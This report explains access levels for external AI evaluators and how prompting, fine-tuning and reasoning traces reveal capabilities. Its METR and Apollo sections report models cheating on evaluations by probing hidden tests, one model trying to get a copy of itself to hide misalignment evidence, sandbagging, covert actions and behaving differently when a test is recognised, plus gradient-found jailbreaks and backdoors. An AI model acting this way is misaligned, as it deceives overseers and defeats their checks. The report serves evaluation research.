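# Levels of access for external AI model evaluators: inference, fine-tuning, model families and guardrail-free models

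## What external evaluators are asked to find out, and what they can be given

An external evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI model somebody else built. Government institutes, non-profits and contractors do this work, mostly on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models also test them and publish results, but readers usually can't check the results. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using external evaluators. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It may also miss a fault unintentionally, because a model might do more things than any one team can test.

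How much an external evaluator can find out depends on the access the developer gives them. Someone who can only type questions into the public product learns only how it answers them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

Four kinds of access recur in proposals for improving external evaluation, either as additions to the access evaluators ordinarily get or as better versions of it. Inference access is permission to send a model inputs and read its outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator's software send thousands of prompts. Fine-tuning access is permission to train the finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards. Model family access is access to several related models that differ in one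 or a few known respects, such as size. A guardrail-free model is a version that has neither training to refuse harmful requests nor filters around it.

### The stages of training and the versions they leave

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that falls as training goes on is the loss. For a text of N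 tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions of the same sort, since both are plausible ways for a document to go on. Much of the finished model's knowledge is already in the base model, including whatever dangerous knowledge the training text contained. Developers also save copies during training, called checkpoints.

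Next the developer trains the model to follow instructions. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. When the scores come from a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model with no training beyond this answers any request it can, including harmful ones. Evaluators call it a helpful-only model.

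Post-training affects what a model can do as well as how it behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A base model is therefore a poor guide to what the finished model can do, even though it already has most of the knowledge.

In the textbook order, refusal training comes after the model has been trained to follow instructions. The developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. In practice, developers often mix the two kinds of training, in which case no helpful-only version exists until someone deliberately makes one.

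Developers add filters last, and filters don't change the main model. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads what the user typed, or what the main model wrote, and blocks some of it. According to the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a deployed system typically combines a core model with smaller models and other software, including moderation filters, a user interface and plug-ins for tasks such as web browsing. A developer can switch off a filter for an evaluator, but can't switch off refusal training because it is in the model's parameters.

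| Stage | What the developer does | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains the network to predict the next token of a very large body of text | Base model, plus checkpoints from along the way |
| Training to follow instructions | Trains on good answers, or rewards them | Helpful-only model |
| Refusal training | Rewards the model for declining harmful requests | Model that refuses, without filters |
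| External filters | Puts classifiers on inputs and outputs | Deployed system |

The terminology is not quite settled. Anderljung and colleagues use "base model" for versions that lack safety mitigations, which would cover the first two rows of the table. The two are very different for an evaluator, because a helpful-only model that fails a task has at least attempted it, while a base model may fail because it continued the prompt as if it were the opening of an essay.

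### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for code that exploits a software flaw and gets a refusal. The model may be unable to write such code, or it may be able to but have been trained to refuse. It may have written the code, and an output filter blocked it. Or it may comply nine times in ten and have refused this time. The evaluator sees the same message in each case, so it matters which question they are trying to answer.

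Evaluators who test a model's capabilities are trying to find out the most it can do. One clear success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue for deeper access mainly to prevent false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability. They also identify the opposite error, overestimating what a model can do, and expect that giving evaluators more time and context would reduce it.

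Evaluators studying a model's tendencies need to find out how often it deceives its user or takes a step nobody asked for in conditions like those of ordinary use, when nobody is pushing it to its limit. The UK government calls this controllability and defines the problem as a tendency to apply capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. Anderljung and colleagues use the same word for whether a model reliably acts as users or developers intend.

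The guardrail question is whether the refusals and filters stop someone who is trying to get past them. It concerns the whole deployed system, and the UK government points out that a red team (testers who play the attacker) cannot find all the flaws in a set of defences unless it can test each component.

These questions require different versions of the model. To measure capability, evaluators want as few obstacles as possible, which means a helpful-only model with filters off and every available elicitation technique (a method for getting a model to perform as well as it can). To measure tendency, they need the version that people will use, since a helpful-only model may behave quite differently. To test guardrails, they need the full system, preferably with the option of turning parts of it off to see which part blocked a request. An evaluator who receives only the deployed system can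 study tendency and guardrails, but each refusal leaves a gap in the capability results.

The questions overlap. The UK government gives autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and runs there, as an example of poor controllability, but also describes it as a set of capabilities. A model must be both able and disposed to replicate, so a test that finds no replication does not show which of the two was missing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more commonly than they once did, which complicates all three questions. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual during it, or might underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

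Evaluators can't learn everything people want to know from access to the model, however extensive. Anderljung and colleagues list a model's impacts, such as the displacement of workers or the spread of disinformation, alongside capability and controllability. To measure those impacts, an evaluator needs data from elsewhere, such as social media companies.

### Where the list of access forms comes from

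Requests for particular kinds of access took their present form in autumn 2023. Until then, the debate had mostly been about whether developers should publish their models or keep them closed. Bucknall and Trager, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked instead what researchers need to be able to do with a closed model. They collected 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023, recorded the kind of access each used, and interviewed 12 researchers. Their taxonomy has five categories.

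*Sampling* starts with prompting and reading the reply. It extends to seeing the scores behind the reply and to controlling how the system picks tokens. The model gives each possible next token i a raw score z_i, its logit, and the system turns logits into probabilities by

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that governs randomness. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest logit wins every time. A higher T gives less likely tokens more of a chance. An evaluator who can see the probabilities knows how close the model came to a different answer, which one sampled reply does not reveal.

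*Fine-tuning* covers supervised training, reinforcement learning, and training with a loss function the researcher writes. *Inspecting* means looking at the model's internals: its parameters, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input), and its gradients, which show how changing each parameter would affect the loss. *Modifying* means changing internals while the model runs, for example by setting one part to zero to see what the model does without it.

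Bucknall and Trager's last category, *meta*, covers which model a researcher gets and what they learn about it, rather than how they interact with it. It includes training data, checkpoints, model families and facts about how the model was built. Models in a family, as they use the term, may differ in size or in the amount and type of fine-tuning they have had, so a helpful-only model and its ordinary counterpart also form a small family.

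Evaluators need to know how the models in a family differ. For example, Jerry Wei and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of instruction training across several models. They left out the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, although both models were available, because they could not determine whether instruction training was the only difference between the two.

The findings on evaluation were fairly reassuring for closed developers. Five of the 15 papers about evaluating models used only an API, compared with none of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people want). Interviewees said evaluators could still do plenty of useful testing with just prompts and outputs, though some added that this would stop being enough as systems grew more capable.

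The counts record only the kinds of access researchers used, which were limited to what they could get. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that access had determined which projects they took up, and studies that nobody could carry out are missing from the counts. The counts therefore show that a good deal of evaluation was possible with inference access in early 2023, but not how much more evaluators would have found with other access.

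The UK government published its own list in the same month, ahead of the international AI Safety Summit that it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. The list is a menu of practices for companies to consider, and expressly not policy that they must enact. It has a reason for each request:

- Evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model securely, because without this they cannot fully assess the risks of a model that spreads widely.
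- They should have versions without safety mitigations, since users may find ways round the safeguards, and anyone who obtains the model itself, by leak, theft or open release, may simply remove them.
- They should have model families, whose members differ in only one or two dimensions such as parameters, data or training compute, so that they can forecast the capabilities and risks of later models.

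A month later, Anderljung and colleagues set out the ASPIRE framework, which stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise. An appendix lists nine kinds of access that evaluators should have. They should be able to prompt the model efficiently and automatically, see its logits, and fine-tune it. They should receive the base model and the model's family, including older versions that developers tend to withdraw. They should also have access to model internals, training data, all the components of the deployed system, outside data on impacts, and background information about the model. The paper cautions that evaluation methods based on model internals were at an early stage.

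The lists agree closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Bucknall and Trager also co-wrote the ASPIRE paper, which refers readers to their taxonomy for the details. The lists present arguments about what evaluators would find useful, but none includes an experiment in which evaluators with more access found something that those with less access had missed.

They also differ over why an evaluator should fine-tune. The UK government wants to know what outsiders could do to a model once they had it, so its case is strongest for models that people can download or that thieves might plausibly take. Anderljung and colleagues want fine-tuning in order to see the full range of what a model can do. Bucknall and Trager provide the underlying idea that fine-tuning may draw out knowledge from pretraining more than it teaches anything new. If that is right, the case for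 fine-tuning applies to every model, including one that will never leave the developer's servers. A developer who accepts only the argument about theft can answer a request for fine-tuning by pointing to its security, but good security does not remove the need to measure what the model can do.

### Three access levels

By 2026 there were several lists of access methods but no common way to describe how much access an evaluator had received. Charnock and colleagues proposed one that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines the three into Access Levels 1 to 3. They drew on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts to define the levels. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

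| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompting through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning); the ability to turn input and output classifiers on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, without filters; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; the classifiers' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the classifiers |
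| Information | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt; a list of mitigations and how well the filters perform; assertions about the developer's own test results | Detailed description of the developer's test methods; settings used when the model runs | Detailed breakdown of datasets; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

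They think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses low systemic risk, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a step change or a case where the decision to release depends on the results. They also think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2 today.

Charnock and colleagues call the levels black-box, grey-box and white-box. A black-box system can be queried but not inspected, a white-box system is open to inspection, and a grey-box system falls between the two. The contents of the levels do not match these names exactly. Logits and some activations count as grey-box access in the general taxonomy, but evaluators get them only at AL3. AL1 is described as "minimal information", yet it includes the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which count as substantial disclosure in the taxonomy. The list of items at each level is therefore a better guide than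 the label to what an evaluator had. Charnock and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point and expect to revise it.

AL1 includes checkpoints and helpful-only versions, but no level includes a model family, the set of models of different sizes that the UK government wanted for forecasting. The scheme concerns tests for dangerous capabilities in existing models, while a family is mostly useful for predicting models that do not exist yet.

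Brundage and colleagues use similar labels for a different scale. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit of a company can support. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. AL2 and AAL-2 are unrelated, except that higher assurance needs deeper access.

### Why the four forms are not one ladder

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into the aspect of a model that a developer shares, the style in which people may use it, and the group that gets it. They argue that the term "spectrum of access" improved on the old choice between open and closed, but may wrongly imply that what people can do with a model grows linearly as access widens. Numbered levels may mislead in the same way, because they suggest a ladder with prompting at the bottom and everything else above it.

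Two of the four forms of access, prompting and fine-tuning, are things an evaluator does to a model. The other two, model families and guardrail-free (or "helpful-only") versions, are things a developer supplies. An evaluator needs both a model and permission to do something with it, and either permission can be combined with any model. For example, they can prompt or fine-tune a helpful-only model, or apply the same prompts or fine-tuning to five models of increasing size. One developer can sell fine-tuning to the public while keeping every helpful-only version to itself, and another can let an institute prompt a helpful-only model but forbid any training.

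The levels in Charnock and colleagues' scheme depend mainly on how much access the evaluator has to the model's internals, not on how sensitive that access is. This is why helpful-only models are in AL1 and fine-tuning is in AL2, even though a model that will help with anything is sensitive to share. An evaluator who prompts a helpful-only model sees only its inputs and outputs, as with the public product, so the access is black-box. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, even when the evaluator never sees them, so it belongs at a higher level.

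An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model can make some of the versions that the developer has declined to supply, perhaps including one that no longer refuses requests. But access to a helpful-only model doesn't replace permission to fine-tune, because the model shows only the skills that the developer's own training brought out. An evaluator who suspects it has others needs permission to train it.

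Readers of evaluation results can't tell from the term "black-box access" whether the model's safeguards were active. The term covers both an evaluator who prompted the finished product with its filters on and one who prompted a helpful-only model with the filters off. If both report that the model could not write a given exploit, the second report is much stronger evidence about what the model can do.

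## What prompting a model can and cannot show

Most external evaluators test models by prompting them. This is enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of what the evaluator can't see.

### How a prompting evaluation works

The evaluator starts by choosing tasks that stand in for the ability in question. In September 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests how well models carry out long technical tasks, reported on whether Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research. METR had API access over 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's conclusion therefore depends on how well these tasks represent real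 AI research.

Next the evaluator writes prompts that set out the task, what the model may use and what form the answer should take. For tasks with several steps, the evaluator also gives the model tools, such as a command line, and scaffolding, which is software that passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the output and prompts the model for its next step. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can significantly affect performance even when the model stays the same.

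The evaluator then runs each task several times, because a model that picks its tokens at random may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A program, a person or another model scores each attempt. With k successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate is k/n.

METR combines the rates from many tasks into one number. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, the tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and METR calculates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The precision of this number depends on how many tasks there are, especially long ones. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made the margins of error for recent models much narrower.

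### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model's success rate depends on the set-up, meaning the prompt, tools, scaffolding and sampling settings. Write p(s) for the success rate with set-up s. An evaluator who is measuring capability wants the highest value of p(s) over every set-up that anyone might use, but can only try some of them, so

best p(s) among the set-ups tried ≤ best p(s) among all set-ups

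A test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. One successful prompt shows that the model can solve a task, even if other prompts fail, but a model that fails with ten prompts may still succeed with an eleventh. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that this can mislead auditors, because the results depend on how the evaluator designed the inputs as well as on the system.

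The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing can get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A model may also have seen the questions and answers in training, or it may cheat.

Cheating made it hard to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June 2026. In one task, the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Although METR had plenty of data,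 the estimate depended mostly on how it scored the cheating. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt 100 times and the model fails every time. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

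(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A success rate of nearly 3% is therefore still compatible with the result. For n runs, the highest compatible rate is approximately 3/n. Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often people can try. Someone who makes 100 attempts with a 3% chance each time has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Tests with fewer runs are much more likely to miss a capability. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of failing 20 times in a row.

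| True success rate per run | Chance of no success in 20 runs | Chance of no success in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 95% | 78% | 1,197 |

Even rare misbehavior can matter. OpenAI found that in about 0.25% of its employees' real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer gives the examples of uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. An outside evaluator who ran 100 similar tasks would probably see no such behavior.

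An evaluator's conclusion from a run of failures also depends on their starting assumption. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. It compares the null hypothesis, the assumption the test starts from, to a legal presumption, which stands unless someone brings enough evidence against it. If the presumption is that the model can't do the task, failures never overturn it, and an evaluator who sees five failures reaches the same verdict as one who sees 500. If the presumption is that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time, the evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to reject it at the usual 5% significance level. Presuming the ability is more cautious because an evaluator then can't clear a model by testing it less.

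These figures hold only if the runs are independent. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 100 runs provide little more information than one.

The 3% bound also covers only the prompt and set-up that the evaluator used. An evaluator who draws prompts at random from a record of what users type can extend the bound to requests of that kind, but not to an attacker searching for the one prompt that works. The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, so a million prompts that each tried a different one would cover less than a hundred-millionth of them. Casper and colleagues point out that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

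### What probabilities, sampling controls and reasoning traces add

Some evaluators receive token probabilities as well as the text of each reply, so they can read a success rate directly instead of estimating it from samples. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7. Each sampled answer is either right or wrong, so an evaluator who sees only text would need dozens of samples to estimate that probability well, while one who sees token probabilities can get it from a single query.

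The saving over a whole test is easy to work out. If p_q is the probability of a correct answer to question q, the variance of one sampled score is

variance of p_q across questions + average of p_q(1 − p_q)

The variance across questions arises because some are harder than others. The average of p_q(1 − p_q) comes from the random choice of tokens, and reading the probabilities removes it. Take a test of 200 questions, half with p_q = 0.9 and half with p_q = 0.3. The variance across questions is 0.09, and the average of p_q(1 − p_q) is 0.15. With one sample per question, the standard error of the average score is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. With probabilities, it is √(0.09/200), or 2.1 points. An evaluator who could only sample each question once would need about 533 questions to get the same standard error.

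This works best for short answers. A working exploit may run to thousands of tokens and can be written in many ways, so no single probability corresponds to success. Even a short answer is harder to assess if the model reasons first, because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. Probabilities do help with rare outputs, because an evaluator can multiply the probabilities of successive tokens to calculate how likely a particular sentence is, even if it would appear only once in a million samples.

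An evaluator who can set the temperature and other rules for choosing tokens can repeat a developer's test with the developer's own settings, or raise the temperature to look for answers that the model rarely gives. Public products may not allow much of this control. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), users can adjust how much effort Claude Opus 5.5 puts into reasoning but can't switch the reasoning off. API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 also can't edit the model's earlier context, a restriction that Anthropic says makes the model harder to copy.

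The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it couldn't find a method or because it found one and decided not to use it. Evaluators ask for the raw trace because some products show only a summary. Even the raw trace may not be a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

### METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

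In 2025 METR tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or models developed soon after it, might pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control, and used reasoning traces to check its results. METR's Lucas Sato later specified that the version tested was gpt-5-thinking. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. Scores alone could not have settled either point, because deliberate underperformance makes a model look less able than it is and undetected cheating makes it look more able.

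The review was useful only if the traces were informative. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, METR might have found nothing. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that neither the capability measurements nor the monitoring results were misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

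An attestation is a statement by the company being evaluated, and an evaluator with only API access can't do much to check it. Readers can check even less, because METR redacted the specific wording of the checklist and some longer extracts from the traces, although Sato said the redactions had no effect on its conclusions.

Later evaluations also relied on information from the developer. In November 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also believed that the developer had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which an evaluator can't establish from the model's replies.

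By 2026, METR was getting more access and information from developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and shared a wide range of non-public information. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided raw traces, a "railfree" version of the model, a guide to setting up its own coding scaffold, updated answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents inside the company.

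The additional access did not fix the problems with the time-horizon estimate. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The access was more useful for studying the model's behaviour. In some incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

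METR found this somewhat reassuring. OpenAI refrains from training the model against its chain of thought, which reduces the pressure to hide its intentions. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and a model that hides its faults can produce the same clean results, and METR says evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to distinguish them.

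Some questions, such as METR's about the pace of Anthropic's research, are not about the model's replies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR later reviewed the company's training and computing data, looked at results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. API testing could not have produced that estimate. But readers have to take it largely on trust, because METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it considered most useful.

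### Filters, version changes and deliberate underperformance

An evaluator who uses a public API may not be testing the model they think they are. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Opus 5.5's hacking skills through the ordinary API would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Evaluators can allow for this rerouting because it is public, but an undisclosed filter could lower the score just as much, and they would have no reason to look for it.

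Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may change a model so much in the weeks before release that the version evaluators tested differs too much from the public one. After release, other researchers can't repeat a test unless the same version stays available to them. Limits on the number of requests may also prevent an evaluator from collecting enough samples for a statistically meaningful result.

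Sandbagging can come from the developer or from the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows what the test contains could correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategically underperformed on capability tests.

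More runs don't solve this problem, because the upper-bound calculation treats each failure as a fair attempt. If a model can do a task but holds back all 100 times, the evaluator records no successes and calculates the same 3% bound as for a model that tried and failed every time. An evaluator who suspects this can look for signs of it in the trace, or use fine-tuning to try to bring out the ability.

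### Models that recognise a test

In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described research in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell them apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot (a planted temptation to misbehave). A model that can do this could try its hardest on capability tests and behave better than usual on alignment tests.

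Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that recognise tests. Some of its evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3, in which the researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Recognising the test reduced o3's covert actions but didn't eliminate them. Within a few dozen runs, an evaluator would very probably catch a behaviour that occurs 13% of the time, though they would underestimate how common it is.

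The model had written those thoughts down, but models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, and found unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition in the reasoning trace. In other work, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written explanations, and 16% of the explanations showed signs of test recognition that the model had never expressed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

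Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that test recognition affects every black-box result. It wants evaluators to have access to raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also thinks external evaluators should be able to suppress test recognition if the developer can do so in its own tests.

The o3 experiment is good evidence for some of this, but editing a reasoning trace only changes text, so a developer could allow it without revealing activations. Anthropic's restriction on editing the context of Opus 5.5 would presumably hinder anyone with a new public account. The case for access to activations depends on recognition that never appears in the trace, and the figures for this come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. A rate of 6.5% doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those cases, and the tools that read activations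 can make mistakes. The suppression experiments are more relevant because they measured behaviour, but Apollo describes the effect only as "some increase". Apollo also tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

Evaluators can also make their tests harder for a model to recognise. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model writes the replies in real conversations that users had with an earlier model. Transformer notes that standard evaluations often rely on deliberately tricky prompts written by experts, whereas this method should show how the model will act in ordinary use. An external evaluator would need the developer's conversation records, which raises privacy problems, but would not need access to the model's internals.

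### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have more than black-box access to a model even when the public never will. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them this way on an open model, then trying them on the closed ones. These prompts often look like gibberish, so someone writing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to find them.

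Access to a model's internals might also help evaluators show that it does not have a certain fault. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's views. Suppose no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. This would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to the user's politics than sample conversations in which it didn't do so. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect, that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly, and that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones.

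Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They mainly compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its parameters. Models that share any one of these can still behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the trained model to learn how it will behave in use. Black-box testing also reveals little about proprietary technology, can cover situations that have not yet arisen, and lets auditors use the same test on many models. Cen and Alur acknowledge that it isn't always sufficient. It can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and auditors may need to supplement it with token probabilities or other information.

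The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two papers address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The auditor there wants to know how often the software selects people from different groups, and sampling is a good way to estimate averages like these. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures, such as backdoors, which sampling is bad at finding.

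A model that recognises a test can behave differently during the test than it would in practice. This weakens one part of Cen and Alur's defence, which says that the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, unlike audits of human recruiters, who could hide their real preferences from the auditor. Their claim is reasonable for a simple program that scores job applications.

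In 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that prompting was enough for many evaluations, though some of their interviewees doubted that this would last. The o3 results suggest that prompting is no longer enough for questions about deception, at least for evaluators who can't read or edit the model's reasoning. For questions about capability, a genuine success is as convincing as it was in 2023, but a failure is now weaker evidence of inability because the model may not have been trying. Evaluators need at least the raw reasoning trace to have much chance of finding out whether it was.

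## How fine-tuning brings out abilities that prompting misses

An evaluator whose prompts have all failed can train the model on the task and test it again. If the model fails almost every time, then usually succeeds after training on a handful of worked examples, it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, because so few examples can't have taught it everything. Longer training can teach a model something new, so short training gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge was already there.

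### Why a few examples can be enough

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text written by expert programmers and beginners, and by people who know the answer and people who are guessing. Later training mostly changes which of these writers it imitates by default.

The usual way to change the default is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, each of which is a prompt x with a good answer y. If the answer has n tokens, the loss is

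L(θ) = −(1/n) × Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. This is the pretraining loss, except that only the answer counts. The model reads the prompt but gets no credit for predicting it. Each gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and after a few steps the model is more likely to write answers like the demonstrations.

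A simplified model shows why so few steps can matter. Suppose the model behaves like a mixture of two writers, a capable one with weight w and a weak one with weight 1 − w:

p(y) = w × p_capable(y) + (1 − w) × p_weak(y)

A gradient step on the answer y raises the log-odds of w, the probability that the capable writer appears, in proportion to r − w, where r is the probability that the capable writer produced y. Suppose w is 0.01. On a multiple-choice question, the capable writer might pick the right letter 90% of the time and the weak writer 25%. Then r is only 0.035 and r − w is 0.025, because the weak writer also often gets the right letter. Now suppose y is a program of 200 tokens, and the capable writer gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the weak writer 0.6. The capable writer is about 10^25 times more likely to have produced the whole program, so r is almost exactly 1 and r −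 w is 0.99, about 40 times as large.

Real models have no single dial like w, but experiments have found two effects we would expect if something similar is going on. One long demonstration does more than many multiple-choice answers, and training on one kind of task improves others that would depend on the same dial.

Researchers still dispute how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches them which format to use with people. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make this hypothesis measurable. They define the information that must be added to a model to reach a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when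 it can use the model's parameters. The program may contain training examples, changes to parameters or a prompt. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so they look for short programs that reach the score, and the lengths of these programs give an upper bound.

Researchers tested three open models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. The researchers also compared copies of two models from different stages of training. The pretrained copies could already perform strongly, but often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. An evaluator who receives a base model may therefore need far more training to bring out an ability than one who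 receives the post-trained model.

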